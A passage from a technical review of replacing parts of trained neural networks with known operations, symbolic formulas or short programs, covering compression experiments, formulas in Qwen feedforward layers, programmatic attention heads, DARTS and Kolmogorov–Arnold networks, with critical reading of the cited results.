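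In one of their experiments, the known operations hindered the network. Computed tomography reconstructs a slice through the body from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. One network multiplied the measurements by learned weights and then applied the fixed steps of a standard reconstruction formula. The other used a single learned matrix instead. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, the first network had 7,680 trainable weights and the second had 126 million.

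With few training examples, the network with known operations did much better. With 2,048 examples, however, the learned matrix did better, and its lowest relative squared error was 0.0023, compared with 0.0030 for the network with known operations. The paper attributes this to the known-operator design, which was meant for scans that miss a whole range of angles, whereas these scans had a few angles spread all the way round. On images of 256 by 256 pixels, the network with known operations did better at every training-set size tested. Known operations can therefore help a great deal when data are scarce, but they can also limit the best performance a network can reach.

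### Why separately measured losses do not add

An obvious shortcut is to replace each part by itself, measure the rise in loss, and add up the rises to predict the total rise from replacing them all. Researchers have tested this in work on compressing language models.

Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) replaced weight matrices with products of two thinner ones in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*. They measured the damage from compressing each block of layers alone, then compressed the blocks cumulatively from last to first. The total damage was larger than the sum of the separate measurements, and the gap grew as they compressed more blocks. The gap was large in Llama 3.2-3B and much smaller in Qwen3-4B.

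The sum of the separate errors can also be higher than the combined error. Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024), in *EvoPress*, removed a set of components from Llama-3-8B, which raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.54 to 188.01. When they removed the same components and some others, perplexity rose to only 24.39.

Replacing two parts together can cause a larger or smaller error than the sum of the errors from replacing each alone. If two parts each output 5 and a later part takes the larger value, replacing either output with zero changes nothing, but replacing both changes the result from 5 to 0. If the parts instead output 4 and −4 and the later part adds them, replacing either output with zero causes an error of 4, but replacing both causes none. Self-repair, in which one part compensates for the loss of another, creates the first kind of interaction whenever the experimenter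 also replaces the compensating part.

How much errors grow also depends on the input. *KVSculpt* (2026) compressed the stored information about earlier tokens that every layer of a language model uses. The squared error in the model's internal values was 220 times larger at the last layer than at the first on easy passages, and up to 5,800 times larger on hard ones. One passage had 2.4 times as much error per layer as another, but its final predictions changed only one-fourteenth as much.

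Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so when the increases in loss from several replacements add, their effects on perplexity multiply. For example, two replacements that each raise perplexity by 20% would together raise a perplexity of 10 to 14.4, not 14. Comparisons between the damage from separate and joint replacements should therefore use the loss.

### Which part to replace first

If all the candidates are fixed in advance and nothing is retrained, the order of the swaps doesn't affect the final network. The order matters if the experimenter stops partway, fits later candidates after putting earlier ones in place, or trains the network between swaps.

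Replacing every part at once is quickest, but if the network fails, it is unclear which replacement caused the failure. Further training may not restore the network's performance, as Heimersheim found with GPT-2's normalisation.

Another approach is to rank the parts by the damage each replacement does alone and start with the least damaging. This needs only one measurement per part and keeps the early damage small. But the parts interact, so the ranking is out of date after the first replacement. Measuring all the remaining parts again after each replacement would fix this, but choosing ten parts out of 28 would then take 235 measurements instead of 28.

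An experimenter who works from front to back can fit each candidate to the inputs it will actually receive, including the errors of earlier replacements. However, the first parts may be the hardest to replace, and their errors have the most layers in which to grow. Working from back to front gives each new replacement inputs without replacement errors, but changes the inputs to the replacements already made later in the network.

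Compression research gives some support for leaving early layers unchanged. *ERC-SVD* (2025) compressed only the last layers of several language models, but compressed them more heavily to save as much memory as compressing every layer would. The final error was much lower this way.

Thoma and colleagues chose how strongly to compress each layer of Llama 3-8B while keeping 60% of the weights. When they based the choice on the damage measured for each layer separately, perplexity was 27.56. Adding a penalty for compressing early blocks reduced it to 16.08. The same penalty made little difference on Qwen3-8B, where perplexity fell from 15.58 to 15.07. They tuned the penalty by testing whole compressed models, so part of the improvement may come from the tuning.

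Sieberling and colleagues search over whole sets of parts to compress or remove, so they don't have to choose an order. Their program starts with one set, makes small exchanges, and keeps whichever version changes the whole model's predictions least. In one test, the program evaluated 56 models to find the best of 8,008 ways to remove six pairs of neighbouring blocks from Llama-3-8B. The same search could choose which parts to replace with known operations.

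### Turning a delay predictor into formulas

In *From GNNs to Symbolic Surrogates via Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Delay Prediction*, Marouani, Singh and colleagues (2025) replaced every learned block of FlowKANet, working from front to back. FlowKANet is a graph neural network that predicts how long data take to cross a communication network. Data flows and the links they use exchange messages in three rounds, and the learned functions consist of adjustable curves instead of ordinary neurons.

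FlowKANet has ten blocks. Two encode the flows and links, six pass messages, and two produce the prediction. Each flow has only eight internal numbers and each link has two, which makes the search for formulas much easier than in a language model. The procedure for each block was:

1. Keep the formulas for all earlier blocks fixed, and leave the later blocks as they were in the trained network.
2. Record the block's inputs and outputs, and use symbolic regression to find formulas that reproduce them. A second program varied the search settings, such as the permitted operators and the maximum length, in up to 250 trials.
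3. Put each candidate into the full model and measure the error of the delay predictions on validation data.
4. Keep the best formula and move on to the next block.

They kept FlowKANet's weights fixed throughout, so this was a frozen swap carried out ten times. Because candidates are tested inside the full model, a formula with a slightly worse fit can be chosen if its errors affect the later blocks less. A formula can also be chosen because its error happens to cancel an earlier one, which improves prediction but makes the formula a less faithful description of the block.

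The table gives the mean squared error on test data, along with R², the share of the variation in delays that the model predicts.

| Version | Adjustable numbers | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowKANet | 20,094 | 40.81 | 0.873 |
| Formulas in all ten blocks | 267 | 54.86 | 0.829 |

Replacing everything raised the error by 34%. That is a modest increase for reducing 20,094 learned weights to 267 constants, although the paper doesn't give a reference replacement that would show how much the error could have risen.

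Marouani and colleagues also trained an ordinary graph network with 98,210 weights. Its error of 38.64 was lower than FlowKANet's, but so was its R² of 0.811. Both can't be lower on the same test data, because R² is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the variance of the delays. The figures for both versions of FlowKANet imply a variance of about 321, while those for the ordinary network imply about 205. The FlowKANet figures before and after replacement are therefore consistent with each other, but the comparison with the ordinary network is unreliable.

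Replacing the early and middle blocks added little error, but replacing the last ones added much more. Marouani and colleagues conclude that the late blocks matter most for accuracy, and suggest leaving them as learned networks. But the order of replacement could produce the same pattern. When they replaced the last block, its input already contained errors from the nine earlier formulas, and no learned block remained after it to compensate. Replacing only the last block of the intact network would show how much error that replacement causes by itself.

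### Formulas in Qwen's feedforward layers

Tan and colleagues tried the least-damaging-first order on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each of its 28 layers contains a feedforward network that takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960, and returns 1,536. These are far too many numbers for symbolic regression, so they first compressed the inputs and outputs with principal component analysis. This method finds the directions in which the data vary most and describes each example by its position along them.

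They kept 32 components of the input and eight of the output. Symbolic regression then had to find eight formulas, each with up to 32 variables, from 6,000 recorded examples. They did this separately for every layer, ranked the layers by the rise in perplexity on validation text, and replaced up to ten of them in that order. They compared the formulas with three other conditions:

- the original model
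- a model that skips the same feedforward networks
- a compression-only model that reduces the inputs and outputs to the same components but still runs the original feedforward networks

The original model had a perplexity of 10.79 on the test text. The table shows how much each change added to that. The last column is the formulas' recovered loss, calculated from these perplexities with skipping as the reference.

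| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Skipped | Recovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 0.34 |

The formulas always did better than skipping, but they avoided only a fifth to a third of the damage. (Tan and colleagues describe skipping as putting an identity function in place of the feedforward network. Taken literally, this would add the network's input to the residual stream instead of adding nothing, which could make the reference harsher than a true deletion.)

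The separate rises in loss don't add up to the joint rise here either. For the first four layers, the separate rises sum to 0.16, but replacing all four together raised the loss by 0.21. For ten layers, the sum is 0.45 and the actual rise was 1.04. The separate figures come from validation text and the joint ones from test text, but this makes little difference, since the first layer's rise in perplexity was 0.441 on one and 0.444 on the other.

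One likely reason is that the ten layers are consecutive (layers 9 to 18, counting from 0). Replacing any one of them seemed fairly harmless while its neighbours were intact, but once all ten were replaced, there was no original feedforward network left between them to correct the errors.

Replacing four layers with formulas made the model 9.8% faster and reduced its memory use by 10.7%. Tan and colleagues place the versions with one to seven replaced layers on the frontier of speed and perplexity for models of similar size. But in their measurements, Llama-3.2-1B matches the perplexity of the version with five replaced layers and is 14% faster.

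### Was the compression to blame?

The compression-only condition separates the damage caused by compression from the damage caused by replacing the original computation with formulas. With up to three layers, compression alone raised the loss as much as compression and formulas together, so most of the damage there seems to come from reducing the data to so few components.

Tan and colleagues make two claims that are hard to reconcile. In the introduction, they write that the performance losses from formulas and from compression alone are "nearly identical across most operating points", and conclude that compression is the main constraint. In their discussion of the experiment, they say that formulas clearly do better than compression alone, especially when replacing more layers. The measurements support the second claim. The losses are nearly equal for one to three layers, but compression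 alone is clearly worse from four layers onwards, and from seven it is worse than skipping the layers.

Formulas can outperform the network they imitate, probably because the compression-only condition gives the original feedforward network an input rebuilt from 32 components, which is unlike anything it received in training. The formulas were fitted to compressed inputs from the start.

Another result fits this explanation. With a fixed number of input components, keeping more output components first lowered perplexity and then raised it. If the network's response to a rebuilt input is partly wrong, passing on more of that response can do more harm. The compression-only condition therefore measures more than the information lost in compression, and it becomes a poor guide when many layers change.

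The results for single layers contain another exception. These are the rises in perplexity on validation text:

| Layer | Compression only | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6 | 106.7 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 1,981.7 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 27 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| All others | 0.42 to 1.23 | 0.44 to 1.26 |

The formulas were clearly at fault in layer 1. Tan and colleagues don't explain this failure, but their search allowed 1/x and exponentials, and either can produce a huge output from an unusual input. Ranking the layers by how much damage replacing each one caused kept layer 1 out of the joint experiment. Replacing the layers from front to back would have ruined the model at the second step.

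### Do formulas over principal components explain anything?

A formula from this experiment might be "output component 3 is 0.4 times input component 5, minus 0.1 times the product of input components 2 and 17". Anyone can calculate the result, but it means little unless we know what the components represent. The force formulas from the graph networks used distances and charges, which physicists already understand. A principal component, by contrast, is a weighted sum of 1,536 internal numbers, chosen because it varies a lot, and it may mix many unrelated features of the text.

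The components also add about 61,000 learned numbers per layer, which project the input onto 32 directions and rebuild the output from eight. Most of the replacement is therefore still a table of numbers nobody can interpret. The table is far smaller than the original feedforward network, which has roughly 41 million weights, but a known operation should have only a few adjustable constants.

The experiment also does not show that the particular formulas matter. The compression centres the data, so formulas that always returned zero would presumably give the layer's mean output. If later layers depend little on the eight output components, such formulas might do nearly as well as the fitted ones. They would then match the compression-only condition without describing the layer.

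Tan and colleagues could test the fitted formulas by replacing the same layers with their mean outputs, and then with linear maps from the 32 input components to the eight output components. If the formulas did better than both, they would have captured some of the layers' non-linear computation. They still wouldn't explain what the layers do until someone worked out what the components represent.

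## Replacing attention heads with short programs

The formulas that Tan and colleagues put into Qwen operated on principal components that nobody could name. Attention heads are easier to describe because a head computes, among other things, a table of weights between tokens, which a person can read alongside the text.

For each token, a head gives a weight between 0 and 1 to every token it can access, and these weights add up to 1. In models like GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The head calculates the weights by comparing a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each of these tokens. The table of weights is called the attention pattern, and a head "attends to" the tokens that get high weights. The head also computes a value vector for every token, averages these vectors using the weights, multiplies the result by a set of output weights,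 and adds it to the residual stream. In "Anna dropped the glass because she slipped", a head might give "Anna" a weight of 0.7 when it processes "she". Most of what it adds at "she" would then be information about Anna.

### Fixed patterns in translation models

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) replaced seven of the eight attention heads in each layer of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, with handwritten patterns such as "put all the weight on the previous token". From English to German, the model scored 24.63 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations, from 0 to 100), compared with 25.02 for a model with eight learned heads. With little training data, the fixed patterns did better, scoring 3 points higher from Vietnamese to English. Fixing the eighth head as well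 made hardly any difference.

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) replaced the learned self-attention in both the encoder and the decoder with fixed bell curves centred on the current token or one of its neighbours. On a small English–German dataset, this model scored 30.3 BLEU, against 30.0 with learned attention. When the heads that carry information from the source sentence to the translation were also fixed, the score fell to 21.1, probably because word order differs between languages, so position alone is a poor guide to which source word to translate next.

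Both groups trained their models from scratch with the patterns in place. Their results show that a translation model can work without most of its learned patterns, but not what the heads of an existing model compute.

### From recorded patterns to Python functions

In June 2026, Hayes and colleagues tried to describe every head of four trained models with a program. The models were BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They proceeded as follows:

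1. They ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and recorded the patterns of every head.
2. They kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed them with the tokens they connect. They gave this list to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a Python function that produces the pattern from the text alone.
3. They ran the function and compared its patterns with the real ones. A function that didn't run got the worst possible score.
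4. They showed Claude the texts on which the function had done best and worst, and asked for a revision. They did this once and kept whichever version did better on held-out texts.

This gave them 1,664 programs, one per head, from fewer than 4,000 candidates. It cost about $150, or nine cents a head.

The filter in step 2 may have hidden much of a head's attention pattern. A 40-token text has 1,600 possible attention weights, so the list would contain 40 of them. If a head attends mainly to the first token from every position, weights on that token fill all 40 places, and the prompt omits the rest of the head's attention.

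To choose between versions of a program, Hayes and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. To report the fit, they used intersection over union:

IoU = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j in the real pattern, and Â_ij is the same weight in the program's pattern. Both sums run over all pairs of tokens. A text of two tokens has four weights, for example:

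| Weight | Real | Program | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 on token 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Token 1 on token 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Token 2 on token 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Token 2 on token 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The IoU is 1.8 / 2.2, or 0.82. Token 1 contributes a perfect match for free, since it has nothing else to attend to.

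When the weights for each token add up to 1 in both patterns, the IoU also shows what share of the attention the program puts on the wrong tokens:

misplaced share = (1 − IoU) / (1 + IoU)

In this example, the ratio is 0.18 / 1.82, or about 10%. The program moved 0.2 of the weight from one token to another, out of a total of 2.

### How well the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues next tried all the programs written for a model on each of its heads, and kept the best match for every head. This raised the fit in all four models. BERT had the worst fit, perhaps because its tokens can attend in both directions, which allows more complicated patterns. For the other three, the paper contains two sets of averages that disagree:

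| Model | Heads | Average IoU, main text | Average IoU, appendix | Misplaced attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 18–24% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 15–20% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | – | 12% |

(The last column applies the formula above to the averages, so it is approximate.)

Weighted by the number of heads, the three averages in the main text come to 75.7%, which agrees with the average above 75% that Hayes and colleagues gave in the original abstract. The revised abstract instead gives a median "as high as 70%". If that is the best median of any model, it is hard to reconcile with an average of 79% for Llama-3B, because the better-fitting half of that model's heads would need to average at least 88%. The revised median is more consistent with the appendix, so the lower figures are safer to rely on.

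TinyLlama did better than GPT-2 on both sets of averages, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised in larger models. Part of the difference may come from the matching procedure. Each TinyLlama head was matched to the best of 704 programs and each GPT-2 head to the best of only 144, and a larger pool will usually contain a better match. Pool size can't explain why Llama-3B, with 672 programs, did better than TinyLlama.

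The program written for a head was almost never the one that fitted it best. Another program fitted better for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, leaving six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama whose own program fitted best. Pairing heads and programs at random would produce one such match per model on average. So in TinyLlama, knowing which head a program was written for did not help predict where it would fit best.

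This is a less serious problem if many of the programs are nearly the same, because a head's own program could then do almost as well as the dozens that rank above it. Even so, a program should count as a description of a kind of pattern rather than a detailed account of the head that prompted it.

### Putting the programs into the models

The swap replaces a head's attention pattern with the program's output. It is a frozen swap because every weight in the model stays unchanged. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in order, starting with those the programs fit best. Because the programs read only the text, errors from earlier replacements can't change the patterns they produce, though they still reach the value vectors.

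Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by 16%. The original abstract gave this as the average of three models, but the revised paper says "as low as" 16%, which makes it the best case. The programs were also written from patterns on TinyStories, so perplexity might well rise more on other text.

The altered models were also tested on other material, using six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics, social situations, and cause and effect. Scores did not fall significantly until more than 30–40% of the heads had been replaced. But each test had only 200 questions, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Averaging over the six tests and asking the same questions before and after the swap make drops easier to detect, but a drop of a few points on any one test could easily go unnoticed.

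Programs that fit their heads better raised perplexity less when swapped in. Across pairs of heads and programs, the rank correlation between IoU and the rise in perplexity was stronger than −0.9 in every model, so IoU is a useful guide to which swaps will do little damage. But a swap can do little damage either because the program is accurate or because the head does little, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

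### Deleting the heads instead

In one of two relevant controls, Hayes and colleagues used programs of the wrong kind. These did great damage, which shows that not just any pattern will work. It doesn't show that the right program contributes anything useful, because much of the damage may have been spoofing.

The other control set the heads' outputs to zero, and this comparison is much less favorable to the programs. Deleting heads did little harm at first. In TinyLlama, it raised perplexity about as much as the programs did until roughly a quarter of the heads were gone. After that, the programs raised it less. The 25% figure in the abstract is therefore close to the point where TinyLlama's programs start to work better than deleting the heads.

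On the multiple-choice questions, deleting heads and replacing them with programs gave overlapping scores for even larger shares of heads, up to about half in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. So Hayes and colleagues could have deleted 30–40% of GPT-2's heads without using any programs and reported much the same scores. Their claim that the programs "almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads goes well beyond this evidence. They do concede that improvements at low levels of replacement may resemble the effect of pruning, and that many of the best-fitting programs are simple.

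### Heads that attend to the first token

A substantial share of GPT-2's heads matched programs that attend mainly to the first token of the text, even though that token usually has little to do with the words that follow. The common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. Putting nearly all the weight on a token with a tiny value vector makes the head's output tiny as well.

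In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) deleted single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Deleting a head that put very high attention weight on the first token hardly changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Deleting other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

This would explain both controls. Replacing heads in order of fit probably means starting with the ones that attend to the first token, since their patterns are the easiest to write down. Deleting such a head, or replacing it with an accurate program, changes almost nothing. A program of the wrong kind moves attention weight to ordinary words, whose value vectors are much larger, so the head's output, previously close to zero, becomes large.

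A program can have a high IoU with a head's attention pattern and still fail to reproduce the head's output. Suppose a head always gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token and 0.1 to the subject of the sentence. A program that gives all the weight to the first token has an IoU of 0.9 / 1.1, or 0.82, which is higher than the average for any of the four models. But if the first token's value vector is close to zero, almost everything the head contributes comes from the subject, so replacing the head with the program would have nearly the same effect as deleting it.

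In trained models, many heads that look idle from their attention patterns are not idle, and some idle heads have patterns that look busy. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of identifying idle heads in 14 language models. They set the supposedly idle heads to zero and checked how many they could remove while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. When they chose heads by their attention weight on the first token, they could remove fewer than 5% on average. With the best rule for each model, usually one based on the size of the head's output, they could remove more than 12%. In the OLMo-2 models, the first-token rule found at most about 2%, while other rules found between 8% and 21%.

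"Attends to the first token" may accurately describe a head's pattern, but a replacement test can't confirm it, because deleting the head gives the same result. Only an improvement over deletion is evidence that the program captures something the model uses. A 16% rise in perplexity is a 0.15 rise in loss. If deleting the same heads raised perplexity by 60%, or 0.47 in loss, the recovered loss would be 0.68, meaning the programs avoided most of the increase in loss caused by deletion. If deletion also raised perplexity by 16%, the recovered loss would be 0.

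Perplexity is also the more sensitive measure here. When Sok and colleagues deleted the quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads that put the most attention weight on the first token, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 0.673 to 0.631, but perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Another pruning method resulted in lower perplexity (10.75) but also lower accuracy (0.572), so neither measure can replace the other.

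### Comparing programs with an average pattern

Deleting the head is a fairly weak baseline. A stronger one averages the head's pattern over many texts and uses that average for every text, which takes position into account but ignores the words. Hayes and colleagues don't report this comparison, but earlier work suggests that a program would have difficulty outperforming the average pattern.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced every head in six language models of the BERT type with its average pattern. They kept the models' weights frozen and trained a small classifier on top for each task. Performance fell by 8% on average, and replacing only half the heads cost little or nothing. For one of the models, RoBERTa-base, they also tried setting the patterns to zero:

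| Task | Original | Average pattern | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Detecting paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Classifying film reviews as positive or negative | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

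The average pattern, which ignores the words, avoided about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing when the task was finding names, but only a quarter when it was judging whether one sentence follows from another. If a program for a head did no better than the average pattern, its rules about grammar or punctuation would add nothing.

The models that originally performed best also lost the most from this replacement, which Hassid and colleagues take as a hint that better models make more use of attention patterns that change with the text. Programs could still fit larger models better if those models put more of their attention weight on the first token but depend more on the little that is left.

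Programs should have their biggest advantage over average attention patterns in heads that look something up. An induction head, for example, finds the previous occurrence of the current word and attends to whatever came after it. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) found that transformers with attention patterns fixed at random values were notably worse than ordinary ones at language modelling and failed at retrieval tasks that depend on this kind of lookup. No fixed pattern can imitate an induction head, but a short Python function can easily describe one. Evidence that programs beat the average pattern in these heads would be more informative than a good fit in many heads that attend to the first token.

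### Fixing patterns halfway through training

In a later engineering study, *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (September 2026), Li, Tai and colleagues trained language models normally for half of the run, then fixed the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads and continued training. They chose the heads whose patterns varied least from text to text, and gave each one a pattern close to its average.

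The pattern is a simple formula. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

where α(j) is a preference for position j in the text and ρ(i − j) is a preference for a certain distance. A high α(1) gives a head that attends to the first token, and a high ρ(1) gives one that attends to the previous token. The two lists of preferences contain one number for every possible position and distance, so this is closer to a lookup table than to a program with a few constants.

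Perplexity rose by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. These increases are far below the 16% in the study by Hayes and colleagues, but the comparison is unfair because half of the training took place after the replacement, which gave the other weights plenty of time to adapt. That may be why the exact pattern hardly mattered. Li and colleagues tried five kinds of pattern in the same heads, including one with random preferences, and found only small differences when they replaced up to a quarter of the heads.

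The choice of heads mattered more. Fixing randomly chosen heads from the same layers nearly doubled the rise in perplexity. With the same amount of training data, fixing the selected heads also worked better than deleting them. But the model did better still when Li and colleagues deleted the heads with the least effect on the loss, instead of those with the steadiest patterns. A head with an easily described pattern can still carry useful information, so it is not necessarily one the model can do without.

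### What the programs leave unexplained

A program replaces only the head's attention pattern. Hayes and colleagues keep the head's value and output weights, which determine what information the head takes from each token and what it does with that information. In GPT-2, these make up half of the head's weights. If a program attends to the subject of the sentence, we still don't know whether the head copies the subject's meaning, its grammatical number or something else. The feedforward networks, which contain most of a model's weights, are also unchanged.

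Some of the programs may not be fully known operations either. Hayes and colleagues let Claude use spaCy, a software library for analysing grammar whose standard parsers are themselves trained neural networks. A program that calls one of these parsers has a clear purpose, but part of how it works is as hard to understand as the head it replaces.

The programs are the worst fit for the heads that would be most interesting to explain. A substantial fraction of heads had an IoU below 0.6, and Hayes and colleagues attribute most of the decline in scores to these heads when many were replaced. They used only one round of revision and a language model that is weaker than newer ones, so better programs for these heads may be possible. Testing them would require replacing heads in a different order, starting with those whose deletion harms the model most.

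## Offering several operations in parallel and pruning them

When a part has many plausible replacements, testing them one at a time is slow. An experimenter can instead put all of them in the part's place at once, let training decide how much each one contributes, and remove those that contribute least:

1. Write down K operations, o1 to oK, that might do the part's job, and give each one the part's input.
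2. Add up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight αk, so that the output is Σ αk·ok(x).
3. Give each operation an adjustable score sk, and calculate the weights with a softmax, αk = exp(sk) / Σ exp(sj). This makes them positive and makes them add up to 1.
4. Train the scores, along with any constants inside the operations.
5. Remove the operation with the smallest weight and train again.
6. Repeat until performance falls by more than an agreed amount, then put back the last operation removed.

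Three operations with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Removing the third raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27 before any further training.

If the rest of a trained network stays fixed, offering several operations in parallel is a frozen swap with K candidates at once. In most of the research, however, the whole network trains with the operations from the start, so we can learn little from the results about any network that was already trained.

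In 2019, Maier and colleagues sketched a network in which every stage offers the same set of known operations. They took the idea of parallel branches from InceptionV1, whose layers apply several filters side by side. Researchers in other fields have since tried similar designs using lists of known operations, with mixed results.

### Differentiable architecture search

The procedure was already becoming a standard way to design neural networks automatically. In 2018, Liu, Simonyan and Yang published differentiable architecture search, or DARTS. Most earlier methods searched through separate designs, which took a lot of computation. DARTS turns the choice of design into a set of scores that training can improve gradually.

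In a DARTS network, each connection between nodes computes a softmax-weighted mixture of all the candidate operations. Training alternates between adjusting the ordinary weights on one set of data and adjusting the scores that determine the mixture on another, because with a single set an operation could get a high score by memorising examples. At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest mixture weight on each connection and discards the others all at once.

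DARTS was designed to find accurate networks, and many of its operations are convolutions with learned weights. *Recovering Quantitative Models of Human Information Processing with Differentiable Architecture Search* (Musslick, 2021) instead uses eight operations that a person can read: zero, x, −x, ax, ax + b, exp(ax + b), the logistic function and max(x, 0). Even a network with only seven connections can combine these in 8^7, or about two million, ways.

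Musslick generated data from three known psychological models and checked whether DARTS could recover them. He ran each search from ten random starting points and compared it with a random search that ran for the same amount of time. With three intermediate nodes, DARTS did better than random search on all three models.

The first model was Weber's law, which relates the chance of noticing a difference between two stimuli to their intensities, I0 and I1. Writing σ for the logistic function, the true and recovered formulas were

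true: σ(I1 − 2·I0)

recovered: σ(1.07·I1 − 1.97·I0 − 0.26)

This is close, but Musslick calls it a sanity check, since ordinary logistic regression could have found the formula too.

The second model describes how performance improves with practice. It multiplies an exponential by the difference between two inputs, but the nodes in DARTS can only add. The search found the exponential and then used several other operations to make up for the missing multiplication. The resulting learning curves didn't fully match the true ones.

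In the third model, three options compete during a decision. The formulas for the change in the first option's activity, x1, were

true: −0.4·x1 + 0.2·max(x1, 0) − 0.2·[max(x2, 0) + max(x3, 0)]

recovered: 0.06 − 0.29·x1 − 0.21·[max(x2, 0) + max(x3, 0)]

The search recovered the competition from the other two options almost perfectly but missed the max(x1, 0) term, probably because the best network had one intermediate node, so each input passed through a single operation, while x1 needs two. On the values of x1 that Musslick used, the best straight-line approximation to −0.4·x1 + 0.2·max(x1, 0) is 0.06 − 0.30·x1, which is almost exactly what the search found. Someone reading the recovered formula would have no reason to suspect that the slope should change at x1 = 0.

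### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, reverse the order. Training first learns a free curve for each connection, and the experimenter looks for a named function afterwards. (The delay predictor that Marouani and colleagues turned into formulas is a network of this type.)

Each connection in a KAN applies its own learned curve to a single number, and each node adds up what it receives. The curves are usually splines, which are smooth chains of polynomial pieces. Sums of one-variable functions can do more than they might seem to. For example, a KAN can multiply two numbers by using squares:

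xy = ½·[(x + y)² − x² − y²]

A later version also has nodes that multiply directly. After training, the user removes the connections that matter least and compares each remaining curve with a list of named functions, such as sine or logarithm. Each named function g takes the form a·g(bx + c) + d, where a, b, c and d are free constants.

A theorem guarantees that any continuous function can be built from sums and one-variable functions, but *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that these one-variable functions may not be simple.

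Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a KAN with a single multiplication node to compute sin(x)/x. The network was accurate, but neither of the two curves it multiplied looked like sin(x) or 1/x, the obvious factors. For any function h that is never zero, sin(x)·h(x) and 1/(x·h(x)) also multiply to sin(x)/x, so training does not favor the readable pair.

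### Matching curves one at a time or in the network

*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing from the same list of 25 functions. Its parallel method is closer to the 2019 sketch than the methods in the other studies.

- Curve matching fits every function to each learned curve separately and keeps the one with the smallest error.
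- Trials in the network start with the most important connection. They put each function there in turn, train the whole network for 100 steps and record its loss, then restore the earlier weights. After keeping the function with the lowest loss, they move on to the next connection.
- The parallel method gives each connection a softmax mixture of all 25 functions from the start. Pruning cuts the list to ten functions and later to five, and a short round of trials checks the final choice.

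They tested the methods on ten formulas from physics, varying the network's width, the strength of a penalty on complexity and the number of rounds of pruning. These are the median squared errors on test data for the six formulas on which all three methods produced usable results:

| Formula | Curve matching | Trials in the network | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.10.7 | 0.0736 | 0.0024 | 0.0106 |
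| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 0.0331 | 0.123 |
| I.12.4 | 0.00038 | 0.00014 | 0.00025 |
| I.34.1 | 0.0188 | 0.0027 | 0.0596 |
| II.34.29a | 0.00022 | 0.00067 | 0.0057 |
| II.6.15b | 0.000222 | 0.000216 | 0.000776 |

Trials in the network did better than curve matching on five of these six formulas and on all of the other four. (On I.12.1, trials with a different type of curve reduced the median error further, to 0.0212.) Because the trials measure the loss of the whole network, they catch small misfits that later additions and multiplications magnify.

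The parallel method did better than curve matching on three of the six formulas and worse on three. On the other four, it produced no valid results in these tests, although in a separate comparison it succeeded on two of them with one of three random seeds. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that pruning began before the weights had separated, so it removed functions that would have been useful. They suggest training for longer before the first pruning, and don't take these failures as proof that the method cannot do the task.

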